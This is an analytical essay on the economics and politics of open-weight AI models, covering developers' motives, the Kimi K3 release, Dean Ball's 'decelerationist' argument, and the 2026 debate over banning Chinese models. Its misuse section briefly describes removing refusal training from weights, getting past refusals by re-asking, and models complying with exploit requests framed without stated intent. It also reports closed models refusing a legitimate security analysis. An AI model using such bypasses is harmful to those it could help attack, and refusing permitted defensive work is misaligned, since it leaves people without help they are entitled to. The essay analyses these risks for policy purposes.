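Alibaba has the most conventional motive. It runs China's largest cloud business, and customers who adopt its free Qwen models often need to rent computing to run them. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive, said he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away to phone makers and earns money from searches and app sales on their phones. Alibaba has published hundreds of Qwen models, but it kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private and sold access through its cloud when it launched the model, its largest to date, in September 2025.

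The Chinese state also supports openness, and Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek had been publishing weights since 2023, so his endorsement was not why they began, but it might make it harder for them to stop. It also lets them give a patriotic reason in public for something they were already doing for business.

### Nvidia

Nvidia makes most of the chips developers use to train and run AI. It also publishes a family of models called Nemotron, often with much of the training data and the methods. Nvidia is the clearest case of a company making a complement to its own product cheap, since anyone who downloads Nemotron needs chips to run it and may well buy them from Nvidia.

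Free models help Nvidia even when somebody else makes them. Its largest customers include Google and Amazon, which design chips of their own and could buy fewer of Nvidia's. If only a few companies had good models, those companies could bargain hard over the price of chips. When thousands of banks, hospitals and start-ups can run a model themselves, Nvidia has many more buyers and depends less on each of them. The benefit to Nvidia is limited because open weights also run on other companies' chips. Meta has adapted Muse Spark Open to hardware from AMD, Apple and Intel.

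Nvidia is much less open with CUDA, its most valuable software, which programmers use to run calculations on its chips. CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia keeps most of the code secret, and the licence restricts the use of CUDA's tools to make programs run on rival hardware. Nvidia probably didn't publish Nemotron out of a general belief in openness, since it doesn't extend that openness to the product that keeps customers from leaving. Being behind other developers does not explain the choice either, because Nvidia would benefit from cheap models even if its own were the best.

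### Openness without acceleration

Some of the people most committed to open models want outsiders to be able to check developers' claims, repeat their experiments and do research without a company's permission, but have no wish to speed up AI.

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, argued that researchers outside the big companies needed access to a large model to study the dangers of such models. He has since campaigned to stop the development of superintelligence, so accelerationism is unlikely to have been his motive.

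The group's Pythia project (2023) gives such researchers material that ordinary users do not need. EleutherAI trained 16 models, with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, on public data in a known order, and saved 154 copies of each one during training. Researchers can therefore check exactly what text a model had been trained on when each copy was saved, and how it behaved at that point. The team tested whether models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training, and found that its position made little difference. Moving private information to an earlier stage of training would therefore not help to prevent a model from memorising it. Nobody could run this test on a model whose developer published only the final weights.

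The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. It publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models along with the weights. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. If the model gives a wrong date, a user may be able to find the page it came from. A description of the data would not be enough for this, so Ai2's releases come close to what critics of the official open-source definition have asked for.

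*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where people from universities, companies, governments and non-profits tried to work out what responsible openness would look like. They disagreed about whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to something else, and whether developers should always have to be open or only under certain conditions. Some thought publishing a model was enough, while others thought the benefits depended on how people governed and used it. The paper also warns of "open-washing", in which a company gets credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need to examine its work.

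Fully open projects usually get less attention and less use than large companies' models, and money is a large part of the reason. A non-profit can publish everything and still be unable to pay for a model near the frontier, so outsiders get complete information about weaker models and little about the ones that matter most. The need for money also makes it difficult to stay independent. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million for open models for science. Slightly more than half was from Nvidia, which gains when more people use open models.

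### What best predicts the decision

Many of these decisions fit a simple rule. Suppose a developer expects to earn A by selling access to a model, and would lose a fraction f of that if it published the weights. Let B be everything it would gain from publishing, such as cheaper complements, new users, better recruits and goodwill. It should publish if

B > f × A.

If publishing a model's weights would gain a developer $1 billion but halve its sales of access, the decision depends on how much it expects to sell. A leader that expects $20 billion in sales would lose $10 billion, so it keeps the weights. A follower that expects $500 million would lose only $250 million, so it publishes. The decision also depends on f, the fraction of sales lost, which is close to zero when customers can already download a model that is just as good.

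Developers that are behind tend to release open models, mainly because they have fewer sales to lose. The Economist noticed in 2023 that the leaders favoured closed models, while the companies trying to catch up favoured open ones. But being behind does not by itself explain some important cases. Nvidia would publish its models whatever its position, Moonshot published a model that was nearly the best in the world, and Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed when it trailed its rivals.

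The sales a company would risk by releasing a model's weights explain the first two cases, since Nvidia makes its money from chips and Moonshot lacks the hardware and the trust to win many of those sales anyway. They also explain why companies so often give away a model just as they replace it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta with Muse Spark Open. Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4. But lost sales don't easily explain why Meta withheld the weights of the first Muse Spark, which it was hardly selling. Perhaps Meta expected to sell it soon or wanted to keep its new team's methods from competitors, but the rule doesn't predict the decision without such guesses.

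Belief in openness predicts what non-profits do, and it probably explains some of what DeepSeek does. It cannot explain why a company releases the weights of one model and withholds those of a better one in the same week. Concern for safety might explain that, but it is hard to distinguish from the profit motive when the most capable model is also the most valuable. Anthropic, for example, has never published Claude's weights, as you would expect from a company that worries about misuse or from one that makes its money by selling access.

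A developer's belief in moving fast is the weakest predictor of whether it will release its weights. Altman has called for guardrails but has also pushed OpenAI to build ever more powerful models, and the company keeps nearly all its best ones closed. Ai2 publishes everything but doesn't urge others to move faster.

If the rule is right, Chinese developers will close more of their best models as they get more chips and win paying customers. Alibaba began to do this with Qwen3-Max. If Moonshot had the best model in the world and enough hardware to serve everyone who wanted it, it would give up a great deal by publishing the weights. Publishing them anyway would be much better evidence that it believes in openness than anything it has done so far.

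## Whether open models speed AI up or slow it down

Moonshot divided accelerationists in July 2026 when it released Kimi K3. Many celebrated a free model that was nearly as good as the best closed ones. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that they should regret the release, because free models leave the leading developers with less money to build the next generation.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model anyone had released. According to Wing VC's *Kimi* (2026), an analysis by a venture capital firm, it scored 57.1 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. (Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, so K3.1 Pro's 55 in October does not mean that it was a weaker model.)

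The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk to three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among those who had not expected a Chinese developer to get so close for another six months, according to Gordon (2026) in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. But Moonshot itself said that K3 still had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two leaders, as Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

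K3 was also more expensive to use than its price per token suggested. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. But K3 used 132 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, more than twice as many as a typical model. It therefore cost $0.94 per task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and three times as much as xAI's closed Grok 4.5 at $0.31. An analyst told Ji and Pedone that running K3 well also took Nvidia systems that cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. Moonshot had so little computing power of its own that it stopped taking new subscribers within three days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

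### What the markets showed

Share prices fell around the world on Friday 17 July. The Nasdaq lost 1.4% and Nvidia 2.2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, fell 7%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Zheng Ge, a Chinese jurist, told the magazine Beijing Cultural Review (2026) that American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days.

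K3 can explain only part of this. *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (Choe, 2026) reports that chip shares had been sliding for weeks because investors thought they had become too expensive. The war with Iran was also pushing up the price of oil, and Netflix had disappointed investors. Li, of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the sell-off in the most popular technology shares had already lasted 17 trading days, and that a Goldman Sachs partner blamed it on crowded positions and borrowed money. Zhao, also of Wallstreetcn, reports that TSMC had unsettled investors by announcing that its capital spending would rise in the coming years. So some of them were selling because they expected the industry to build too much.

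Some reports attributed more of the selloff to K3 than it could have caused. TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* says the rout had many causes, but lists a fall of more than 6% in South Korea's main index among that Friday's moves, even though the South Korean market was closed that day for a holiday.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had said that the final training run of the model underlying R1 used less than $6 million worth of computing, and investors feared that developers would soon need far fewer chips. A week after the release, Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day, about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any American company.

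That fear proved wrong, at least for the next two years. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024, and they expect to spend nearly three times as much in 2026. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* points out that R1 helped raise demand by popularising models that reason before answering and so need more computing per question.

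Share prices can fall because investors expect lower profits or because they need to sell, so a fall is weak evidence about the speed of AI development. If somebody found a way to train equally good models with half the chips, Nvidia's shares might fall even as AI development sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose profits matter most in this dispute, had no publicly traded shares in July 2026. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own open-weight models, had one of the largest falls that Friday, losing almost 30%. Its investors were probably worried about a better competitor, whether or not that competitor's model was open.

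Companies do not necessarily cut spending when their shares fall, either. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's parent company lost about $500 billion of market value in one day in October after disappointing results. That was more than Zheng's estimate of the loss for the whole American AI sector after K3. Google left its 2026 capex forecast unchanged and said it would spend significantly more in 2027.

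### Ball's argument

Ball made his case the day after K3's release, in a social media post that onusoz (2026) reproduces in full. He wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex". He reasoned that a customer who can use a good model for little more than the cost of running it will not pay much extra for a slightly better one. Closed developers would therefore have to cut their prices, leaving them less profit to invest. Investors would also expect less from them and offer less money. The developers would then buy fewer chips, and more capable models would arrive later.

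He was surprised that people who call themselves accelerationists were so pleased. He suspected that they like open models because nobody can govern them, and that many do not regard building and selling frontier models as a legitimate business. He wrote that when he worked in the White House, a surprising number of them asked him to support a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. He thought this led to "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service.

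The remark about communism drew most of the angry replies, but it is a separate claim. A state could run AI as a public service and still develop it very fast, as the United States developed the atomic bomb.

Ball later corrected his main point, saying he meant only capex at the margin. Companies would keep building data centres, but fewer than they would have built without open models. The corrected claim is more plausible but much harder to test, because nobody can observe what the companies would have spent otherwise, so rising capex after DeepSeek and K3 does not refute it.

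Ball's employer sells closed models, so it has an interest in the matter. But Lambert, who has spent much of his career building and promoting open models, says Ball is right about the economics.

### What happens to the profits

An example with invented figures shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year from a model that costs $20 billion a year to run. An open rival then forces it to cut prices by 40%, and the lower prices raise usage by 30%. Revenue falls to $39 billion (50 × 0.6 × 1.3), while the cost of running the model rises to $26 billion (20 × 1.3).

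| $ billion a year | Before the open rival | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 39 |
| Cost of running the model | 20 | 26 |
| Gross profit | 30 | 13 |

Gross profit falls by more than half, even though people use the model more. The original amount of use would now bring in $30 billion and still cost $20 billion, leaving a profit of $10 billion. Use would have to triple to restore the old profit.

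Costs may fall as well as prices. Meta told investors in October that it expected Muse to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. With a tenfold fall, the developer in the example would spend $2.6 billion and make a profit of $36.4 billion, more than it made at the start. But without the open rival it would have made $48 billion, even if use had not grown. The rival would still reduce its profit by about a quarter, which supports Ball's claim about the margin.

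However, the example also complicates Ball's argument. The developer needs 30% more computing to run the model, so its spending on that rises from $20 billion to $26 billion. Cheaper AI has reduced the money available to train the next model but increased the need for chips to run the current one, and both kinds of computing count as capex.

This is central to Wing VC's argument that K3 is good for chip makers and for companies that host open models. Wing VC cites estimates that Anthropic makes a gross margin above 80% on access to its models, while these hosts make 40 to 45%. It multiplies the gap of about 35 percentage points by a market of $250 billion in 2030, and concludes that some $90 billion a year could move from model developers to the companies that provide the computing.

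That calculation leaves out the customers. A closed developer with a margin of 80% spends $20 to run work it sells for $100. A host with a margin of 45% would charge about $36 for work that costs the same to run. So the developer loses $80, the host gains about $16 and customers save about $64. Whether capex rises depends mostly on what customers do with that $64. The industry will need 2.75 times as much computing if they spend it all on more AI work, but no more than before if they spend it on something else.

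William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for them. According to The Decoder, the same will happen with AI. It might, but greater efficiency only sometimes increases total use, depending on how many new uses people find at the lower price.

The largest spenders' combined capex forecast for 2026 hardly changed between July and October, and Microsoft told investors that demand for its computing still exceeded supply. This is weak evidence about K3's effect, though, because companies commit to data centres years ahead. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. If open models reduce capex, the effect may not show until the companies sign their next contracts.

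The four companies may also have become more sensitive to bad news. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the previous 12 months, 70% less than a year earlier. As it shrinks, they will have to borrow more, and lenders will care about how much AI is likely to earn.

### Whether a poorer developer slows down

Ball's argument also assumes that a developer with lower profits will do less to improve its models. The developer may have less to spend, but it has more reason to spend it on a better model. Suppose its current model earns $30 billion and a better one would earn $40 billion, a gain of $10 billion. Then an equally good open model is released, and the current model earns only $5 billion, while a better one would earn $25 billion. The gain from building the better model has doubled to $20 billion, although the developer is worse off either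 way. If the better model costs $15 billion to build, the developer would build it only after the open model's release.

The developer would still have to find $15 billion, and its current model brings in a third of that, so it would depend on investors, as the leading developers already do. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and a reported net loss of $38.5 billion, according to Wing VC. Expected profits therefore matter more than current profits for now, and investors will keep funding developers only if they think a lead of a few months is worth the cost.

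Closed models also force prices down. When K3 came out at $15 per million output tokens, two closed models were cheaper: xAI charged $6 for Grok 4.5 and Meta charged $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.1. If anything that cuts the leaders' margins is decelerationist, then so is ordinary competition between American companies. Few accelerationists would accept that, since most of them think competition makes technology advance.

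### How much capability depends on spending

Even if open models reduce capex, they slow AI down only to the extent that its progress depends on capex. That progress comes mainly from the computing power that capex buys, called *compute*, and from better algorithms, which get more capability from the same compute.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world when they came out, with fewer than 10^26 operations, a number outsiders have usually overestimated. Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

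These statements are compatible because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They try out many ideas on small models, and most of the ideas fail. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress, and lists compute for experiments as one of the things that produce better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. In this model, a slowdown in compute therefore slows progress by more than its direct effect on training.

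The size of the effect is easy to work out for assumed figures. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Suppose that the compute used to train the best models would also triple each year. The two together multiply effective compute by 18. Now suppose that open models cut the growth in compute from threefold to twofold:

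| What slows down | Effective compute grows each year by | Time to make a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 6 = 18 times | 12 months |
| Compute only | 2 × 6 = 12 times | 14 months |
| Compute, and algorithms slightly | 2 × 5 = 10 times | 15 months |

(The last column assumes that each multiplication of effective compute by a given factor brings the same gain in capability, so the time is 12 × ln 18 divided by the logarithm of the slower rate.)

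A large cut in the growth of compute would therefore delay the frontier by two or three months a year, which is a modest slowdown. Open models would probably have to badly damage the closed developers' finances to cause a cut that big.

K3 is better evidence about how much compute followers need than about how much leaders need. A week before its release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, then came close. It said that changes in K3's design and training made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a developer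 three months behind could match the leader's model with between a third and a half of the compute.

Leaders have to use compute to find out what works, and followers can avoid repeating some of their failures. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would soon have less to copy.

### Shared research

Ball also omits the main way openness speeds AI up, which is by letting researchers build on one another's work. Onusoz replied sarcastically to his post that nothing slows progress "as much as open sharing of knowledge and science".

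In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected that sharing code and research would generally speed AI up, even though inventors would keep less of the profit from their ideas. He also thought it could make the race more dangerous, because rivals who know nearly everything the leader knows would be too close behind for it to pause safely. He therefore suggests that openness could bring faster progress and less time for safety, the opposite of what decelerationists want.

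However, Bostrom was writing about science and source code, and publishing a model's weights reveals much less. For example, other developers cannot learn from K3's weights which of Moonshot's experiments failed. Moonshot also published a technical report, which probably did more for other researchers' understanding than the weights did.

Lambert traces one idea from open research to the frontier. Older language models compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. Researchers, many of them at universities, developed methods that need less computation because they keep a running summary instead. They introduced one called Gated Delta Networks in late 2024. Moonshot built a related method into K3, and Alibaba's Qwen models use a similar one. The published idea reached some of the world's best models in less than two years.

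Developers also build directly on published models, so they don't have to repeat all of the original developer's work. Cursor, an American company that makes tools for programmers, based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines used text generated by K2.5 to train its first model, Inkling.

Closed developers benefit too, because they can read what others publish while keeping their own discoveries secret. If a closed leader loses sales to open rivals, this free research may make up for part of the loss. Nobody has measured whether the gain is bigger than the loss, and that is the most important missing measurement in this dispute.

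### Who uses open models and who pays

Lambert agrees with Ball that open models will slow the arrival of the most transformative AI. But he argues that they speed up the spread of AI, because they lower the price of any given level of performance and let companies adapt a model to their own work. He thinks both effects are good, because slower progress at the frontier gives people more time to deal with new dangers, and wider use gives more of them a say in how AI develops.

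He expects this kind of diffusion to start slowly because thousands of businesses have to learn to build their own tools. Figures that Wing VC has collected suggest that software developers, at least, have moved quickly. OpenRouter and Vercel run services that let developers send work to many models. Menlo Ventures invests in AI companies, including Anthropic.

| Source | What it shows |
|---|---|
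| OpenRouter, tokens | American developers' share fell from about 70% in June 2025 to 30% in June 2026 |
| Vercel, tokens | Open-weight models had 29% |
| Vercel, spending | Open-weight models had under 4% |
| Menlo Ventures, large companies' AI work at the end of 2025 | Closed models did 89% |

Judging by the Vercel figures, customers paid on average about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Anthropic alone took 61% of the spending with 32% of the tokens. Customers seem to send their routine work to cheap models, as the delivery company DoorDash does in giving "lower-level work" to Kimi.

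So far, open models account for a great deal of use but very little spending. Some of that use is work that nobody would have paid closed developers to do, so they lose no revenue from it. But the spending figures do not show how much more closed developers could have charged without open rivals. Developers who use OpenRouter and Vercel are more willing than most customers to switch models, which probably explains why Menlo Ventures found so much less use of open models in large companies.

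These figures support Lambert's argument more than Ball's, because diffusion through open models is already visible, while the damage to closed developers' income is still mostly a forecast. But Lambert concedes that if closed models get too far ahead, being able to customise a weaker model will not be worth much to a company.

Zheng objects to the word "decelerationist". He accepts that open models slow AI down if AI's speed is measured by the growth of capital spending at the leading closed laboratories. But he says that Ball treats a loss for a few companies as a loss for AI in general. He also says that Ball's surprise at the accelerationists reveals that Silicon Valley takes acceleration to mean higher returns on capital rather than the spread of knowledge. Zheng points out that steam engines and electricity contributed to growth mainly by spreading through the economy, long after they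 were invented.

He is right that most of the benefit came later, and an accelerationist who wants AI to save lives should care about diffusion as much as invention. But he is unfair to Ball, who was writing about capex because it pays for better models, a concern people can have without owning shares. Steam also had to be invented before it could spread, and the AI that people hope will cure ageing does not exist yet.

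The dispute is partly about which of these things accelerationists want to speed up. For Verdon, progress means more energy and more intelligence per unit of energy. A free model that wastes tokens and runs in thousands of data centres could serve the first goal well, even if it delayed the next breakthrough.

Verdon nevertheless agreed with Ball in part, and proposed a tariff on Chinese models. This fits poorly with his hope that open models will keep power from concentrating. The tariff would also be hard to apply, because tariffs are usually a percentage of an import's price and these models are free to download. The government would probably have to tax American companies that host or use the models. If it taxed a host that charges $4 per million tokens at 50%, the customer might pay $6, which would protect some of the closed developers' profits by making AI more expensive for everyone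 else. American open-weight models such as Muse Spark Open would not be taxed and could keep undercutting the closed developers.

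## The arguments for and against restricting open weights

Verdon's tariff would make Chinese models more expensive to protect American developers. Some American officials wanted to go further for security reasons, and by late July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Start-ups, large technology companies and Anthropic all publicly opposed a ban within a week, for different reasons.

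### The letters of July 2026

On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, sent the first letters to President Trump and other officials. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that they asked for targeted safeguards and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reports a warning from Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle, that a ban would make hundreds of companies collapse immediately and force start-ups to pay more to developers such as Anthropic. "Immediately" is probably an exaggeration, because many of them could switch to American models, but they did have a lot to lose. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models.

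Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues that open weights make AI cheaper, keep the market competitive and let customers control their own data. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It does not mention China, as Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

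Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published *Our position on open-weights models*, in which Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

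| Who | Position | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Signed | More people running models means more buyers for hardware |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Signed | They rent out computing for any model, but also own stakes in Anthropic |
| Meta, Mistral | Signed | They publish weights themselves |
| Replit, Perplexity | Signed | They build products on models and want cheap ones |
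| OpenAI | Signed late | It sells closed models, but has reason to fear official control over releases |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | It sells only closed models, so limits on open rivals would help it |

OpenAI's signature is the hardest to explain, because two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government dictating which models companies may offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

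David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American developers from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Nearly everyone in the dispute had a stake in the outcome, but that alone does not make their arguments wrong.

### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do without it:

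marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose criminals already cause $1 billion of damage a year with existing tools, and would cause $1.3 billion with a new open model. The marginal risk of releasing the model is the extra $300 million a year. If another developer is going to publish an equally good model in two months anyway, holding back the first one prevents only about $50 million of damage. The first open model to reach a new level of ability adds the most risk. Muse Spark Open probably added little, because people could already download stronger Chinese models.

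Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued in June that advances in open models had made the debate over restricting the best closed models moot. If strong hacking ability is already public, keeping one more model private achieves little.

This reasoning can justify a long series of releases whose combined effect nobody would have accepted. If each of ten releases makes attacks 5% more damaging than the one before, no single release looks serious, but together they increase the damage by 63%. Regulators therefore need to compare each model with those available at a fixed date in the past, as well as with the latest rival.

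### After the weights are out

Both sides agree that nobody can recall published weights. The open letter's signatories admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can still release them later, but cannot take them back after release. That is a good reason to wait when nobody knows what a new model can do, though it gets weaker as people learn more. Keeping weights private is not completely safe either. The letter's signatories point out that attackers can breach closed developers, and a thief who copied the weights could use them without the public knowing.

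The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs that screen questions and answers, and can ban customers. Only the refusal training comes with downloaded weights, and users can undo it by training the model further or by editing out the internal activity that leads it to refuse.

In several recent tests, open-weight models complied with potentially harmful requests without anyone removing their safeguards. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. The non-profit SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, according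 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model therefore failed twice as often, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is very good at programming can evidently gain much of its hacking ability without training on material about cyberattacks.

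Removing data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because someone who wants the missing skill back has to supply the material and pay for more training. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as a promising way to make open weights safer.

### Cyberattacks

Most of the evidence on open models and misuse concerns hacking. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a test of turning flaws into attacks, it scored lower than both.

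Independent testers find a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar lag in hacking ability, which it measures by how long each task would take a human expert.

| Tester | Open-weight models tested | Months behind on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
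| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The testers use different methods, so the last row does not show that the gap has widened again. Lyptus also finds that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 5.7 months. Open models lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long.

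A model that is less capable than the leading ones may still be able to do harm. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, according to Forkast. An attacker who can try many companies does not need to succeed every time. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

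The letter's signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They are right, but defenders do not always need open weights to get them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after Anthropic gave it access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not then available to the public. Mozilla had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Access to the model gave Mozilla an advantage over attackers that it would have lost if Anthropic had published the weights. Buterin's defensive acceleration would favour giving defenders access first.

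Mozilla is famous, and smaller defenders cannot count on the same treatment. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used a Chinese open model to analyse the logs of an attack on its own systems because closed models had refused, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Legitimate defenders can get access by registering, but the developer still decides who counts as legitimate.

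Even a quick repair can help attackers for a while, because Firefox's source code is public and anyone can read a fix and work out the flaw before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had already shown that Mythos Preview could do the same kind of work, which used to require scarce experts. GLM-5.3's marginal risk comes from giving this ability to people with $1,000 but no expertise and no access to a restricted model.

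This evidence supports delaying the release of an open model that is better at hacking than any earlier model until defenders have had time to use an equally good one. Z.ai waited two weeks while selected security partners tested GLM-5.3. That was better than no delay, but organisations often take months to install updates. The evidence does not support withholding a model that is no better at hacking than one people can already download.

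### Biology

Amodei expects attackers to have a much bigger advantage in biology. He worries that capable models could soon help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. The human immune system cannot be patched the way software can. The air filters and rapid vaccines that Buterin wants would reduce the attackers' advantage, but there are not yet enough of them.

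His argument about defence is convincing, but it is far less clear how much today's open models would help an attacker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, although less often than the other Chinese models it tested. But CAISI graded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look just as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

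To estimate the marginal risk, researchers would need to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only textbooks, search engines and older models. They could use harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as an attack. Refusal rates cannot replace this comparison, because a model that answers a dangerous question may only repeat what is already in a library, and a lack of laboratory skill may hold an attacker back more than a lack of information.

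Even a very small increase in risk can matter. If a release raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it causes an average of 10,000 more deaths a year. No experiment is precise enough to tell an increase of 0.1 points from zero. Two people who agree about all the evidence will therefore still disagree about restricting a model if one requires proof of harm before restricting it and the other requires proof of safety before allowing it.

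Society can learn from experience with hacking because attacks are frequent and mostly survivable. A first mistake with a virus could kill millions of people, and nobody could recall the model afterwards. It therefore makes sense to be stricter about biology than about hacking. Present evidence is not enough to determine how strict to be, so it also makes sense to spend heavily on better tests.

### Whether many eyes make models safer

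The letter's signatories compare open models to open-source software, which became more secure because many programmers could inspect it. The comparison holds only partly, because nobody can find a flaw by reading a trillion weights the way a programmer can find a mistake by reading code. Researchers instead have to study how a model behaves and what happens inside it as it runs.

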